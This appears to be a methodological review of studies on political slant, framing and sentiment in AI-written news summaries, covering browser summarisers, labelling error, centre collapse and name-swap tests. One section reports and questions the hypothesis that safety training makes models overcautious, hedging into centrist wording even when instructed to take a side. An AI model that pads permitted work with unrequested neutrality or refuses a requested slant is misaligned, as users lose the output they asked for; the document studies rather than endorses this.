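| Comet | 21% | 19% |

Only Edge showed a statistically significant difference in its treatment of the two sides. The difference remained after adjusting for the article's topic and length and the outlet's politics.

Two tests of the overall change showed significantly less political bias in the summaries than in the source articles. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test compares the size and direction of changes within pairs, and McNemar's test, used for two-way labels, checks whether changes in one direction outnumber those in the other. With more than 41,000 pairs, however, even a very small change can be statistically significant.

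Xia and colleagues write that 30.8% of slanted articles received more neutral summaries, while only 2.6% of neutral articles received slanted ones. But if 94.7% of neutral articles stayed neutral, the second figure should be 5.3%. The 2.6% seems to be the average of the rates for moving left and moving right, which should be added together.

### A shift to one side or a narrower range

Attenuation rates don't show directly whether the summaries favour one side overall. Suppose three of ten articles lean left, four are centrist and three lean right, scored −1, 0 and 1. If a browser moves two articles from each side to the centre, the average slant stays at zero but the spread narrows, and only two summaries are still slanted. If it moves two right-leaning articles to the centre and two centrist articles to the left, six summaries are still slanted, but the average shifts left by 0.4. If it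 moves all three right-leaning articles to the centre and changes nothing else, fewer summaries are slanted and the average also shifts left.

The number of texts with each score separates these effects. The table below uses Xia and colleagues' published totals. "Non-centrist" means any score other than zero.

| Texts | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Non-centrist | Mean slant (−2 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
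| Source articles | 21.2% | 18.0% | 39.2% | −0.019 |
| Edge summaries | 15.8% | 9.4% | 25.2% | −0.063 |
| Chrome summaries | 16.7% | 15.5% | 32.1% | −0.007 |
| Comet summaries | 19.4% | 17.9% | 37.3% | −0.004 |

Chrome narrowed the range of political slant without favouring either side much. The average moved slightly to the right only because the articles were slightly left of centre and the summaries were almost exactly at the centre. Comet barely changed the range or the average.

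Edge narrowed the range most and also moved the average to the left, away from zero. The number of left-leaning texts fell by a quarter, while the number of right-leaning texts fell by almost half. The average moved by only 0.044 on a five-point scale, equivalent to moving about one article in 23 one step to the left. A reader would be unlikely to notice this in a single summary, but someone who read only Edge summaries would see far fewer right-leaning texts.

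Edge, which showed the clearest political shift, was also the most accurate of the three browsers. GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, classified 88.3% of the sentences in an average Edge summary as supported by the source article, compared with 83.4% for Comet and 76.6% for Chrome.

### How much attenuation could be labelling error

Even if a browser's summaries preserved the slant of every article, some would seem less slanted than their sources because the model judge makes mistakes. Suppose 400 of 1,000 articles are slanted, every summary keeps its article's slant, and the judge mislabels 10% of texts at random.

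The judge will label 420 articles as slanted, of which 360 are slanted and 60 are not. It will then label 90 of their summaries as centrist. Of these labels, 36 will be mistakes about slanted summaries, and 54 will be correct labels for summaries whose articles it had mislabelled. The attenuation rate will be 90 out of 420, or 21%, even though no summary changed the slant of its article.

Conversely, 90 of the 580 articles that the judge labels centrist will have summaries that it labels slanted. That is only 16% of the group, so attenuation will look more common than its opposite, even though each occurs 90 times.

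Random errors move equal numbers of texts in each direction, so they should leave the total number of slanted texts unchanged. If the total falls, random error can't fully explain the change.

| Browser | Slanted articles attenuated | Net fall in slanted texts |
|---|---|---|
| Edge | 43% | 36% |
| Chrome | 29% | 18% |
| Comet | 20% | 5% |

Comet's 20% attenuation rate corresponds to a net fall of only 5%. The published figures imply that Comet wrote centrist summaries of about 1,000 slanted articles and slanted summaries of about 750 centrist ones. Random error of just under 6% would produce 750 changes in each direction, which alone would give an attenuation rate of about 14%.

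The number of slanted texts fell by 261 for Comet, which is too large a drop to be chance, but most of Comet's apparent attenuation could still be noise. For Edge, the number fell by 1,922, so most of the attenuation must come from something other than noise.

The 14% is an upper limit on what random error could contribute, because some of the 750 centrist articles may really have received slanted summaries, for example if Comet left out the other side's reply. The judge may also make the same mistake about both an article and its summary, which leaves the label unchanged. That would explain how a judge that disagreed with a person about a fifth of the time could produce so few changes.

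Errors that always go in one direction are harder to detect. A summary contains fewer clues than a full article, so the judge might label short texts centrist more often. The instruction to ignore views that an author merely describes could also lead the judge to label a summary centrist even if it explicitly reports the article's position.

Dutta and colleagues found that five model judges gave television news similar overall distributions of partisanship, which suggests that the overall distribution doesn't depend much on the choice of judge. But judges whose distributions match can still disagree about individual texts, and those disagreements create false attenuation.

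A better design would use one judge to sort the articles into left, centre and right, and another to score both the articles and the summaries in each group. The first judge would still put some articles in the wrong group, but its mistakes would no longer make the summaries look more moderate than the articles, provided the two judges make different mistakes.

Xia and colleagues found more frequent attenuation in articles that run against their outlet's politics, which noise could also explain. Right-leaning articles were attenuated 62% of the time in left-leaning outlets, compared with 42% in centrist ones. A right-leaning label on an MSNBC article is more likely to be a mistake than the same label on a centrist outlet's article, so the MSNBC article's summary is more likely to get a centrist label. The browsers may also treat articles that go against their outlet's politics differently,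 or respond to the outlet's name.

### Stances towards the two parties

The audit's results for party stance seem to show a clear advantage for Democrats. On average, the browsers softened 41.2% of pro-Republican articles but only 22.6% of anti-Republican ones. They softened pro-Democratic and anti-Democratic articles at almost equal average rates, 34.9% and 33.3%.

Xia and colleagues read 20 of the articles and their summaries to find out why. They concluded that praise is easier to neutralise because it often depends on positive wording, selective emphasis or one-sided quotation, while hostility more often takes the form of substantive criticism, which a summary has to report. They also found that anti-Republican articles tended to be entirely about criticism of Republicans, while criticism of Democrats was often a secondary theme in articles that favoured Republicans. Of all the anti-Democratic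 articles, 27% were also pro-Republican, compared with 14% of anti-Republican articles that were also pro-Democratic.

The argument about praise doesn't fit the results for Democrats. If praise were generally easier to neutralise, the browsers should have softened pro-Democratic articles more often than anti-Democratic ones, but the rates differed by less than two points.

Labelling error is another possible explanation. There were 8,739 articles with a neutral stance towards Republicans, 835 favourable ones and 4,203 hostile ones. If the judge wrongly labelled 2% of the neutral articles as favourable and another 2% as hostile, each group would contain about 175 mislabelled articles, which is a fifth of the favourable group but only 4% of the hostile group. The favourable group would therefore show more false attenuation.

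The net changes support this explanation for two of the browsers.

| Browser | Pro-Republican articles softened | Net fall in pro-Republican texts | Anti-Republican articles softened | Net fall in anti-Republican texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 53% | 44% | 24% | 20% |
| Chrome | 40% | 22% | 24% | 19% |
| Comet | 31% | 14% | 20% | 15% |

When texts that became favourable or hostile are included, the difference disappears in Comet and shrinks from 16 points to three in Chrome. It remains large only in Edge.

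The opposite problem arises for Democrats, where the attenuation rates are similar but the net figures differ. Anti-Democratic texts fell by 22% to 33%, depending on the browser, while pro-Democratic texts fell by only 5% to 17%.

Neither set of percentages shows which party gains more overall, because the groups differ in size. The 22.6% of anti-Republican articles that the browsers softened amounts to about 950 articles, while the 41.2% of pro-Republican ones is about 344. Average stance accounts for group size. On a scale from −1 to 1, the source articles averaged −0.100 towards Democrats and −0.244 towards Republicans, a gap of 0.144. All three browsers' summaries were less hostile to both parties. The gap fell to 0.138 in Comet and 0.128 in Chrome, but rose to 0.152 in Edge.

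Edge's summaries contain some direct evidence that it treated pro-Republican and pro-Democratic articles differently. Edge usually introduced its text as a "clear, concise summary", but in 3.5% of cases it wrote "neutral" instead of "concise". It did this in 6.6% of summaries of pro-Republican articles and 1.9% of summaries of pro-Democratic ones. In one of the 15 sets of summaries that the researchers compared, Comet reported that the author argued it was misleading to blame Trump for something, while Edge wrote that the article discussed whether Trump was responsible and argued that the criticism oversimplified key facts. Edge kept the author's position but stated it more mildly.

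The gap between 6.6% and 1.9% is too large to be chance, but the word "neutral" appeared in only about 55 summaries of pro-Republican articles. Edge softened about 440, so whatever triggers the word can explain only a small part of the result. The word could also have influenced the judge. Removing the opening sentence and scoring the summaries again would show whether it did.

### Differences between topics

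Xia and colleagues calculated a "partisan shift" for each of 19 topics:

partisan shift = (p(L→N) − p(R→N)) + (p(N→R) − p(N→L))

Here p(L→N) is the share of left-leaning articles with neutral summaries, and the other terms are defined similarly. The result is positive if the summaries shift to the right and negative if they shift to the left. For immigration, 16% of left-leaning articles and 36% of right-leaning ones had neutral summaries, while 2% of neutral articles had right-leaning summaries and 10% had left-leaning ones. The result is (16 − 36) + (2 − 10), or −28 points.

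The table shows the first part of the calculation for the topics that the researchers discuss.

| Topic | Articles | Left-leaning articles attenuated | Right-leaning articles attenuated | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 528 | 16% | 36% | −20 |
| Abortion | 188 | 29% | 36% | −7 |
| Gender and diversity | 310 | 19% | 25% | −6 |
| Economy | 1,408 | 32% | 29% | +3 |
| Religion | 350 | 30% | 26% | +4 |
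| Guns | 162 | 36% | 28% | +8 |
| Israel and the Middle East | 1,234 | 45% | 33% | +12 |

Xia and colleagues suggest that the pattern follows issue ownership, the public's tendency to associate an issue with one party or trust that party more on it. Summaries moved left on abortion and gender, which people associate with Democrats, and right on guns, religion, the economy and national security, which they associate with Republicans. Immigration is an exception. It is traditionally a Republican issue, but summaries of articles about it moved left.

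The formula can also produce a shift when every summary keeps its article's slant. Suppose that, of 100 articles on a topic, 30 lean left, 60 are neutral and 10 lean right, and that the judge mislabels 10% of texts at random, always by one step. On average, 18% of the articles labelled left and 30% of those labelled right would seem to become neutral. About 6% of the articles labelled neutral would seem to move right and 9% left. The partisan shift would be −15 points because there are more left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones.

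If most of the slanted immigration articles in the audit leaned left, this could account for part of the −28 points and explain why immigration doesn't fit issue ownership theory. The change in average slant would be a better measure for each topic, because random errors would cancel out. Xia and colleagues have published their data, so anyone can calculate this change.

The result for guns seems to conflict with Vijay and colleagues' polarisation index, which leaned furthest towards the Democrats on that subject, but both could be correct. If the articles lean left, a summary could move towards the centre and still be closer to a Democratic version than to a Republican one. The browsers are also much newer than the models in that study, and 162 gun articles are too few for an eight-point difference to be reliable.

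### Anger, fear and sentiment

In their summaries, the browsers changed the articles' emotion more than their politics. GPT-5.2 found some anger in 59.5% of the articles, but in 40.6% of Comet's summaries, 33.3% of Chrome's and 20.2% of Edge's. These net changes are too large to be explained by random error. Comet hardly narrowed the political range, but it still removed the anger from many articles.

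Fear fell less, from 77.6% of articles to between 65.3% and 72.4% of summaries. Comet reduced the fear in 17% of fearful articles but added some to 14% of articles without any. Xia and colleagues read 70 articles where all three browsers had increased the fear, usually because the summary stated a threat or criticism directly and dropped the article's caution and context. For example, an MSNBC article discussed over 20 paragraphs whether Americans would receive "DOGE dividend checks", with calculations and quotations from both sides. The summaries opened by saying that the payments would almost certainly not happen.

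Removing emotion from an article can change its slant when most of the emotion comes from one side. In the gun-bill article, the grief comes from Ruiz, who supports the bill. A summary that removed it would probably lean less to the left than the article, even if the browser treated all emotion the same way.

Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, measured changes in sentiment directly. They call this framing, but they mean only whether a text is positive, negative or neutral. (Pastorino and Moosavi, by contrast, look for the presence of a frame.) Their framing-change rate is

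φ = (1/n) Σ 1[f(article) ≠ f(summary)]

where f is the sentiment label and the bracket counts 1 when the labels differ and 0 when they match. They used GPT-4o mini to label 1,000 news interviews from CNN and the American public broadcaster NPR, along with summaries by four models.

| Model | All changes | Neutral to negative | Negative to neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 26.2% | 7.3% | 13.1% |
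| GPT-3.5-turbo | 24.8% | 8.6% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.1% | 7.7% | 9.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.9% | 8.0% | 8.9% |

The formula counts every change equally, so a rate of 22% doesn't show whether summaries became more negative or less. The last two columns show the direction of the changes. For Llama 3 8B, about as many interviews changed from neutral to negative as from negative to neutral, which is what random error would produce. Phi-3-mini changed nearly twice as many from negative to neutral as from neutral to negative, so random error is a less likely explanation for its changes.

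Alessa and colleagues also tested 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics, where the changes were much more one-sided. Phi-3-mini turned 21.2% of all the reviews from positive to neutral and only 1.6% from neutral to positive. The method can therefore detect a consistent change in sentiment, but it can't measure political slant, because criticism of a Democrat and criticism of a Republican both count as negative.

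### Which content remains

Savgira, Kreiss and Hosseinmardi studied the partisanship of summaries in *What Stays and What Goes* (CHI 2026), using their own prompts with chatbots rather than a browser's built-in feature. According to Xia and colleagues, the summaries were less ideologically biased than the articles, and they differed between liberal and conservative outlets. Because the two studies agree, the reduction in bias is less likely to be peculiar to browsers, although labelling errors could have affected both.

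*LLM-Mediated Information Systems*, the web page of a related research project, describes the broader question as what content "stays" and what "goes" when a model condenses a text. A researcher could answer this without giving every summary a political label, for example by recording how often summaries of the gun-bill article kept Ruiz's story, the police chiefs' support, the fine and Hale's objection.

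Which of these the summary keeps may depend on where they appear in the article. Alessa and colleagues divided each interview into three equal parts and measured how similar the summary was to each. In 4.0% to 6.1% of cases, the summary was clearly more similar to the beginning than to the middle. Favoring the beginning might be good editing for a news article, because reporters usually put the most important facts first. But the gun-bill article opens with the families and leaves Hale until near the end, so a summary that relied on the opening would keep the article's left-leaning slant and might strengthen it. If the article had opened with the fine and Hale's objection, relying on the opening would push the summary to the right.

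## Framing rates and the pull towards the centre

A summary can lean less than its source article and still give the story an angle that an editor would have left out. Researchers can detect this by comparing a system's framing rate, the share of its summaries that contain a frame, with the rate for human-written summaries.

### How Frame In, Frame Out measures framing

For their benchmark, *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi gathered 15,499 summaries that 27 systems wrote of BBC articles. The articles come from XSum, where each human-written summary is a single sentence. A summary counts as framed if it presents the story through an identifiable interpretation, for example by assigning blame, using a judgemental word or leaving out one side.

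A jury of three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-nano) labelled each summary "framed" or "not framed" by majority vote. An expert in linguistics then labelled 320 of the summaries by hand and settled doubtful cases with a second expert. Cohen's kappa between the jury's labels and the experts' was 0.616, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

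The experts found framing in 77.8% of the summaries that the jury had labelled framed, and in 16.3% of those it had labelled not framed. Pastorino and Moosavi use these two shares as weights. Each summary scores 0.778 or 0.163, depending on the jury's label, and the average is the system's calibrated framing rate. If the jury labels a share p of the summaries framed, then

calibrated rate = 0.778p + 0.163(1 − p) = 0.163 + 0.615p

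If the jury labels 60 of 100 summaries as framed, the calibrated rate is (60 × 0.778 + 40 × 0.163) / 100, or about 53%.

The weights confine every system to a range from 16.3% to 77.8%, and they shrink a 10-point gap in the jury's labels to about 6 points. They can't change the order of the systems, because a higher p always gives a higher rate. (A footnote in the paper mentions small changes in the ranking, which must have some other cause.)

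In practice, the range is probably narrower still. The published figures imply that the jury correctly labelled roughly 80% of framed summaries and 80% of unframed ones. If so, a system that never framed anything would still have 20% of its summaries labelled as framed, and its calibrated rate would be just under 30%. A system that framed every story would have a calibrated rate of about 66%. The calibrated rate is therefore better for ranking systems than for estimating how often each one frames the news.

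The experts checked only machine-written summaries, but the researchers applied the same weights to the BBC's summaries. If the jury misses more of the framing in an editor's restrained prose than in a model's, the BBC's measured framing rates are too low and the models look worse by comparison than they should.

### Size, fine-tuning and topic

Larger models such as GPT-4, Claude and LLaMA had higher framing rates than smaller ones such as BART and FLAN-T5, and several of the larger models exceeded the BBC's rate. The smaller models often fell below it, but Pastorino and Moosavi warn that many of the summaries from these models were poor. A sentence may be too garbled to contain a frame.

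Model size doesn't seem to be the cause. Within the same family, larger models had slightly lower framing rates, with a correlation of −0.44 between size and framing rate. Fine-tuning on XSum made a clearer difference, lowering rates by about 8 to 19 points (95% confidence interval) compared with the base versions. That makes sense, because the fine-tuned models had learned to imitate the same kind of BBC summary that serves as the human baseline.

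The BBC's calibrated rate was highest for political news, at about 53%, and nearly all the larger models exceeded it. It was lowest for health and science, at 31%, and many of the larger models exceeded that too. These rates convert back to about 60% and 24% in jury labels. A jury that mislabels 20% of unframed summaries would produce a figure close to 24% even if the BBC had framed hardly any of its health and science stories.

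Length may distort the comparison between models and editors. Framed texts averaged 147 words and unframed ones 83, according to the paper, and both figures are far too high for single sentences. Either many systems wrote much more than a sentence, or the figures count characters instead of words. If the systems did write more, they had more opportunities than the BBC's editors to add a frame.

The paper's latest revision dates from May 2026, but the summaries it analyses come from two collections published in 2024. The systems include GPT-2, T5 and GPT-3, and even the strongest are now old. The results show that capable models can use framing more often than editors do, but they don't show that current chatbots still do.

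### Centre collapse

Kennedy and colleagues tested newer models and measured political direction, which the framing rate leaves out. The models first had to label 12,000 news articles as left, centre or right. The reference labels came from AllSides, with a third of the articles in each category.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the reference label most often, 48% of the time, followed by GPT-5 at 47.5%. Random guessing would score 33%, and so would labelling every article centrist. All five commercial models used the centrist label too often. Kennedy and colleagues call this centre collapse, and found a milder form in three of the four smaller open models. The fourth, Llama 3.1, tended to place articles further right than AllSides did, which the researchers interpret as a left-wing bias in the model.

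The articles may explain part of the pattern. An article labelled left could be a routine report with few signs of its politics. When an article gives so little evidence, "centre" is the safest guess, because it can't be wrong by more than one step.

For the second task, each model summarised another 1,000 articles under the faithful, centrist, left and right instructions. The summaries were about 100 tokens (roughly 75 words) long. One model, Gemini 3 Pro, labelled them all. The table shows how often its label matched the instruction or, for faithful summaries, the AllSides label of the source article.

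| Model | Faithful | Centrist | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 44.2% | 92.4% | 95.3% | 83.4% |
| GPT-5 | 43.1% | 93.6% | 88.8% | 60.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.6% | 97.4% | 84.5% | 61.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43.5% | 95.2% | 64.4% | 52.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 40.9% | 95.2% | 51.9% | 32.4% |

On average, Gemini recognised the intended slant in 77% of these models' left-steered summaries but only 58% of their right-steered ones. It labelled most of the rest centrist and rarely assigned them to the opposite side. The smaller open models were much harder to steer to the right, and Gemini recognised at most 17% of any one model's right-steered summaries. It recognised 72% of Ministral 3's left-steered summaries, but 25% or less for each of the other three models.

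Grok 4 was the easiest model to steer both left and right. Its lead was larger on the right, where it scored 22 points more than Claude, which had the second-highest score.

Gemini was the only judge, so the study can't show why steering to the left worked better. The models may have written milder summaries when steered to the right. Or they may have written equally partisan summaries for both sides, with Gemini worse at recognising right-leaning text. A judge that recognised 85% of left-leaning texts and 61% of right-leaning ones would produce Claude's scores from equally partisan summaries.

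Rozado's test of a deliberately right-wing model suggests a third possibility, that right-leaning writing contains fewer distinctive phrases. A researcher could test the judge by giving it opinion columns by conservative and liberal writers and comparing how many it recognised from each side. Until then, the differences between models are more reliable than the difference between left and right, because the same judge scored all the models.

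### Weak scores for faithful summaries

None of the models scored above 44.2% for faithful summaries. A summary that keeps its article's political slant should have the same label as the article, so the scores suggest that most of the summaries did not keep it.

The judge accounts for much of this. In the first task, Gemini's label matched the AllSides label for only about 47% of the full articles. A model that returned every article unchanged would therefore have had a faithful score of about 47%. If every summary had been centrist, the score would have been 33%. Grok's 44.2% is close to the highest score a model could normally get with this judge.

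Kennedy and colleagues attribute the low scores to the articles, which were less openly partisan than the steered summaries. This fits with Gemini's trouble labelling the articles. A better test would compare Gemini's label for each summary with its label for the original article. This would show whether the slant had changed, even where Gemini and AllSides labelled the article differently.

Gemini overuses the centrist label, which could also have hidden some of the slant in the steered summaries. The effect can't be too severe for strongly left-leaning text, since Gemini recognised 95% of Grok's left-steered summaries as left-leaning, but it could easily affect milder summaries.

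### Does safety training cause centre collapse?

Developers train chatbots to avoid harmful answers. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that this can make a model overcautious, so that it uses centrist language even when told to take a side. Their best evidence is that the easiest model to steer was Grok, whose developer, xAI, says in its documentation that it tries to avoid needless refusals on controversial subjects.

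The paper first calls safety training "one possible explanation", but its conclusion states that safety training strongly shapes political framing. The study didn't test that claim, because it never compared the same model with and without safety training.

Some of its results also fit the explanation poorly. The small open models were the hardest to steer, but this may only mean that small models are worse at following instructions. When labelling articles, Claude and GPT-5 used "left" and "right" more often than the other commercial models, including Grok. If lighter safety training made Grok less centrist, the effect should probably have appeared in both tasks.

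Other researchers have compared models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, gave 84 unfinished sentences to both versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The earlier version completed "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege". The later version called abortion access a complex and sensitive topic and began listing arguments for and against. Tam also derived a partisan scale from the model's internal activity, and the range of scores on it was less than a quarter as wide after the training.

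This supports the idea that training makes a model's text more balanced. But Tam's comparison covers all the training between the two versions, including the part that teaches a model to follow instructions, and it doesn't involve summaries. Llama 3.1 8B is also the model that didn't overuse the centrist label in the study by Kennedy and colleagues, so balanced writing and centrist labelling don't always go together.

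A second comparison found that models moved to the left after chatbot training. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, asked three models whether they supported or opposed dozens of policies. Before this training, the models gave a mix of liberal and conservative answers, and most of their average positions were near the middle. Afterwards, all three were close to the average for voters who call themselves strong Democrats.

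The difference in format could explain why these results differ. As Tam argues, a model can present both sides when completing a sentence, but not when it must choose "support" or "oppose". Training may therefore teach models to write balanced text when the format allows it, without making their answers moderate when they must choose a side.

Aldahoul and colleagues also found that Grok models gave the most conservative survey answers on average. That might help explain Grok's success with right-steered summaries, but it doesn't explain why Grok also did best with left-steered ones.

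A developer could test this explanation directly by training two copies of an open model, one without the safety examples, and giving both the four instructions. If only the copy trained with the safety examples wrote centrist summaries when told to take a side, that would strongly support the explanation. Xia and colleagues say their audit can't determine whether the browsers' attenuation comes from the underlying models, hidden instructions, safety policies or product design.

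### More framing than editors, less slant than articles

The framing benchmark and the browser audit seem to conflict. Pastorino and Moosavi found that many large models frame the news more often than the BBC's editors, while Xia and colleagues found that browser summaries lean less than their source articles. Another summary of the gun-bill article shows how both can be true:

> Families who have lost children to gun violence saw the state senate pass background checks on private gun sales on Tuesday. Senator Tom Hale, a Republican, said the bill would burden law-abiding owners.

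This summary opens with the families, so it has a frame that the roll-call version lacks. But it leans less to the left than the article because it leaves out Ruiz's grief and gives Hale about half the space. If a model wrote it, it would count as framed in the framing benchmark but could count as more neutral than its source in the browser audit.

The two studies also measured different concepts, framing and political slant. A frame can favour neither the left nor the right, like the word "scandal" in the summary about mislabelled meat. A model could therefore add drama to many stories, which would raise its framing rate, and still weaken the slant of partisan ones.

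However, the browsers don't seem to have added much sensational wording. They summarised 86.6% of the articles that had clickbait or sensational wording without using any. Frames like "scandal" may therefore be less common in newer products than in the systems Pastorino and Moosavi tested, although sensational wording is only one kind of framing.

Length could also matter. One sentence about the gun bill can hardly fit the families, the fine and the party-line vote, so whichever fact it includes will dominate. The browser summaries were longer, with 880 sentences in a sample of 90 summaries that Xia and colleagues checked by hand, or nearly ten each.

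One experiment could remove most of these differences. An editor and a current model would each summarise the same articles at the same length, and one jury would check the articles and both sets of summaries for frames. Suppose the jury found frames in 80% of the articles, 60% of the model's summaries and 40% of the editor's. That would mean the model removes some of the articles' framing, but less than the editor does.

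### Is the centre neutral?

In the steering test, Gemini labelled more than 92% of the five commercial models' centrist summaries as centrist. That label doesn't show whether a summary was fair. The problem is clearest when one side's claim is plainly better supported, as with the claim that Barack Obama was born in Kenya. He was born in Hawaii. Suppose an article reports that a politician has repeated the claim and that officials in Hawaii have confirmed the birth record. A model could summarise it in either of these ways:

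> Barack Obama's birthplace is in dispute again. A politician says he was born in Kenya, while officials in Hawaii say he was born there.

> A politician has repeated the false claim that Barack Obama was born in Kenya. Officials in Hawaii have confirmed his birth record there.

A model judge could easily label the first summary centrist because it is halfway between the two sides, and might label the second left-leaning because it contradicts one of them. But only the second gives readers an accurate idea of the evidence.

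*The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) uses Obama's birthplace to illustrate false balance, which means presenting opposing views as equally credible when the evidence clearly favours one. In its example, which is subtler than the first summary, a writer accepts that Obama was born in Hawaii but says it is fine for others to keep questioning it.

Balance is easier to defend when people disagree about values. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) define a neutral answer as one that wins as much approval as possible from both sides while keeping their approval equal. They asked 7,434 Americans to rate chatbot answers about 20 disputed issues. On a scale from 0 to 1, answers that gave each side a short paragraph averaged 0.68 among people on the conservative side of an issue and 0.69 among those on the liberal side. GPT-5.4's default answers averaged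 0.60 and 0.72.

Stray and colleagues chose questions about values, such as whether to favour a carbon tax, and excluded factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing. They suggest that seeking approval from both sides would also encourage accuracy, but they haven't tested this. In the birthplace case, it might discourage accuracy. People who believe the false claim would probably prefer the first summary, so the two sides could approve of it more equally than of the accurate one.

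The gun bill raises both kinds of question. Whether safety justifies a burden on gun owners is partly a question of values, so a summary can reasonably report both answers. But it is a question of fact whether background checks reduce killings, and if an article cites strong evidence on this, a summary that presents the evidence as just one side's opinion favours the other side.

Centrist wording can also favour one side if a model uses it selectively. One political bias listed in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) is appealing to "complexity" only when a conclusion is inconvenient. For example, a model might call evidence for gun control complex but report evidence against it without qualification. Each summary might look centrist, and the bias would appear only when many are compared.

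Models don't hedge about everything. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports that none of the three models it tested resorted to false balance when users were sceptical of science. Llama asserted the scientific consensus about three times as strongly when the user expressed doubt. These were replies to users, though, not summaries. A summary also has to reflect its source, so a model may keep the doubt when an article treats a settled question as open.

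### Keeping a journalist's moral wording

Centrist wording can remove information even when the facts are not in dispute. Xia and colleagues point out that emphasis and emotional tone can convey how important or urgent an event is. In the gun-bill article, the fact that Ruiz wept helps readers understand what the vote meant to her, but the roll-call version omits it.

*News is More than a Collection of Facts* tries to preserve morally charged words in summaries. It uses 400 articles in which people had marked such words, with 60 of them set aside for testing. The researchers compared five instructions for writing a summary of up to 200 words. Crowd workers highlighted the passages in each article that they considered morally framed, then rated how well each summary preserved them. Eight media and communication experts separately rated the summaries of 24 articles. The scores below are for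 Llama-3-70B, and both ratings run from 1 to 5.

| Instruction | Marked words kept | Crowd rating | Expert rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the article | 5.85 | 3.15 | 2.83 |
| Preserve its moral framing | 6.49 | 3.22 | 3.46 |
| List the moral words, then preserve them | 7.31 | 3.20 | 3.67 |
| Preserve the words found by a trained classifier | 8.75 | 3.40 | 3.96 |
| Preserve the words marked by people | 10.02 | 3.33 | 3.71 |

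The crowd workers rated the last two methods significantly higher than the other three. The experts preferred all four special instructions to the ordinary one, but they rated too few summaries to rank the four. Scores on automatic measures of general quality changed little, except that they were slightly lower for the simple instruction to preserve moral framing.

Keeping more of the marked words didn't always lead to higher ratings. The list marked by people preserved the most words, but neither group of raters gave it the highest rating. Across articles, the number of words kept did not correlate significantly with the crowd's ratings.

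Quotations attribute moral words to the person who said them. "This will save some other mother's child" is a strong moral claim, but with Ruiz's name attached, readers will know the view is Ruiz's. Quotations made up 9% of the text in the test articles but contained 16% of the morally charged words. Ordinary summaries had about one quotation each, while those written from a list of words had between three and four.

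A model told to preserve moral framing can also add it. When the model had to find the moral words itself, 23.4% of the experts' comments on its summaries were about moral language added to neutral passages, compared with 2.4% when it was given the classifier's list of moral words. The classifier was far from perfect, but its choices matched the human markings about twice as well as the model's did.

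This method keeps an article's framing whether or not the framing is fair. The researchers suggest showing readers two summaries, one that preserves the framing and one that neutralises it. For the gun bill, the families version could appear next to the roll-call version. The pair would work less well for an article that cast doubt on Obama's birthplace, because the first summary would repeat the doubt and the second might describe a dispute. Readers could see both without learning that the doubt is unfounded.

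## Swap tests: changing only the politician or the outlet

In a swap test, a researcher gives a model the same article twice with one name changed, and attributes any consistent difference between the two summaries to that name. The article's lean is the same both times, so a left-leaning collection of articles can't by itself produce a difference.

The gun-bill article ends by saying that the governor, a Democrat, has promised to sign the bill. Suppose a researcher changes "Democrat" to "Republican" in that sentence, and a model mentions the governor in 60 of 100 summaries of the first version but 40 of 100 summaries of the second. The article's sympathy for the families can't explain the difference, because both versions express the same sympathy.

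Steen and Markert (2023), in *Bias in News Summarization*, showed that without a swap, the content of the articles can distort a measure of bias in the summaries. They measured how far the balance of male and female words in summaries was from an even split. On CNN/DM, a program that picked three sentences at random scored 0.15, which looks biased. A deliberately sexist program, which favoured male words in sports stories and female words in family stories, scored only 0.02, because the articles mentioned men more often and the program happened to cancel this out. Adjusting for the balance of the articles didn't fully solve the problem. The sexist program then scored 0.10, but a program that ignored gender and merely wrote longer summaries of sports stories scored 0.14.

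Researchers changed the first names, pronouns and titles in 683 newswire documents to create 13,660 versions, each with half the people male and half female. BART, PEGASUS and Llama 2 included men and women in their summaries at nearly the same rate, with odds that differed by 4% at most.

Politicians and parties are harder to swap than ordinary first names. Calling Hale a Democrat would make the gun-bill article contradict its statement that all 21 Democrats voted for the bill. A Republican governor who signed a bill that every Republican senator opposed would also be bigger news than a Democratic governor who signed it, so a good editor might mention him more often. A difference between the summaries therefore shows that the model responded to the swap, but not that the response was unfair.

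A model can write two different summaries of the same article, so a test that measures only the size of changes, not their direction, needs a baseline, such as the difference between two summaries of the unaltered article.

### Trump and Biden

Zhou and Tan (2023), in *Characterizing Political Bias in Automatic Summaries*, applied the method to American news from 2020 and 2021. They had 174,307 articles that mentioned Donald Trump but not Joe Biden, and 93,933 that mentioned Biden but not Trump. They replaced Trump's name with Biden's throughout the first group and did the reverse in the second. Four systems, all older than ChatGPT, then summarised both versions of every article. PreSumm copies whole sentences from the article, while PEGASUS, BART and ProphetNet write their own.

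When one man's name replaced the other's in the same article, summaries by PEGASUS, BART and ProphetNet named Biden more often than Trump, whichever man the article was originally about. PreSumm's summaries did so only when Biden replaced Trump. Zhou and Tan call this "reduced emphasis of Trump's presence" in the published version of their paper, *Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization*.

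Testing both directions rules out the explanation that the systems just dropped names that seemed out of place. In that case, they would have mentioned Biden less in articles written about Trump, but they mentioned him more.

The size of the effect is unclear because the paper reports only significance levels. With 174,307 pairs of summaries, an average difference of about 2% of a standard deviation would meet even the strictest threshold (p < 10⁻²⁰). A reader would not notice a difference that small, but the actual difference may be larger.

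Counting names may also understate how much the summaries said about Trump. In Zhou and Tan's word lists, PEGASUS, BART and ProphetNet all used "president" more in the Trump summaries, in both directions of the swap. For example, one article reported the death of Norma Long, a longtime Biden employee. BART's summary of the original said she had worked for "Vice President Joe Biden". After the swap, its summary opened with "The president made a quick stop in Delaware", which refers to Trump without naming him.

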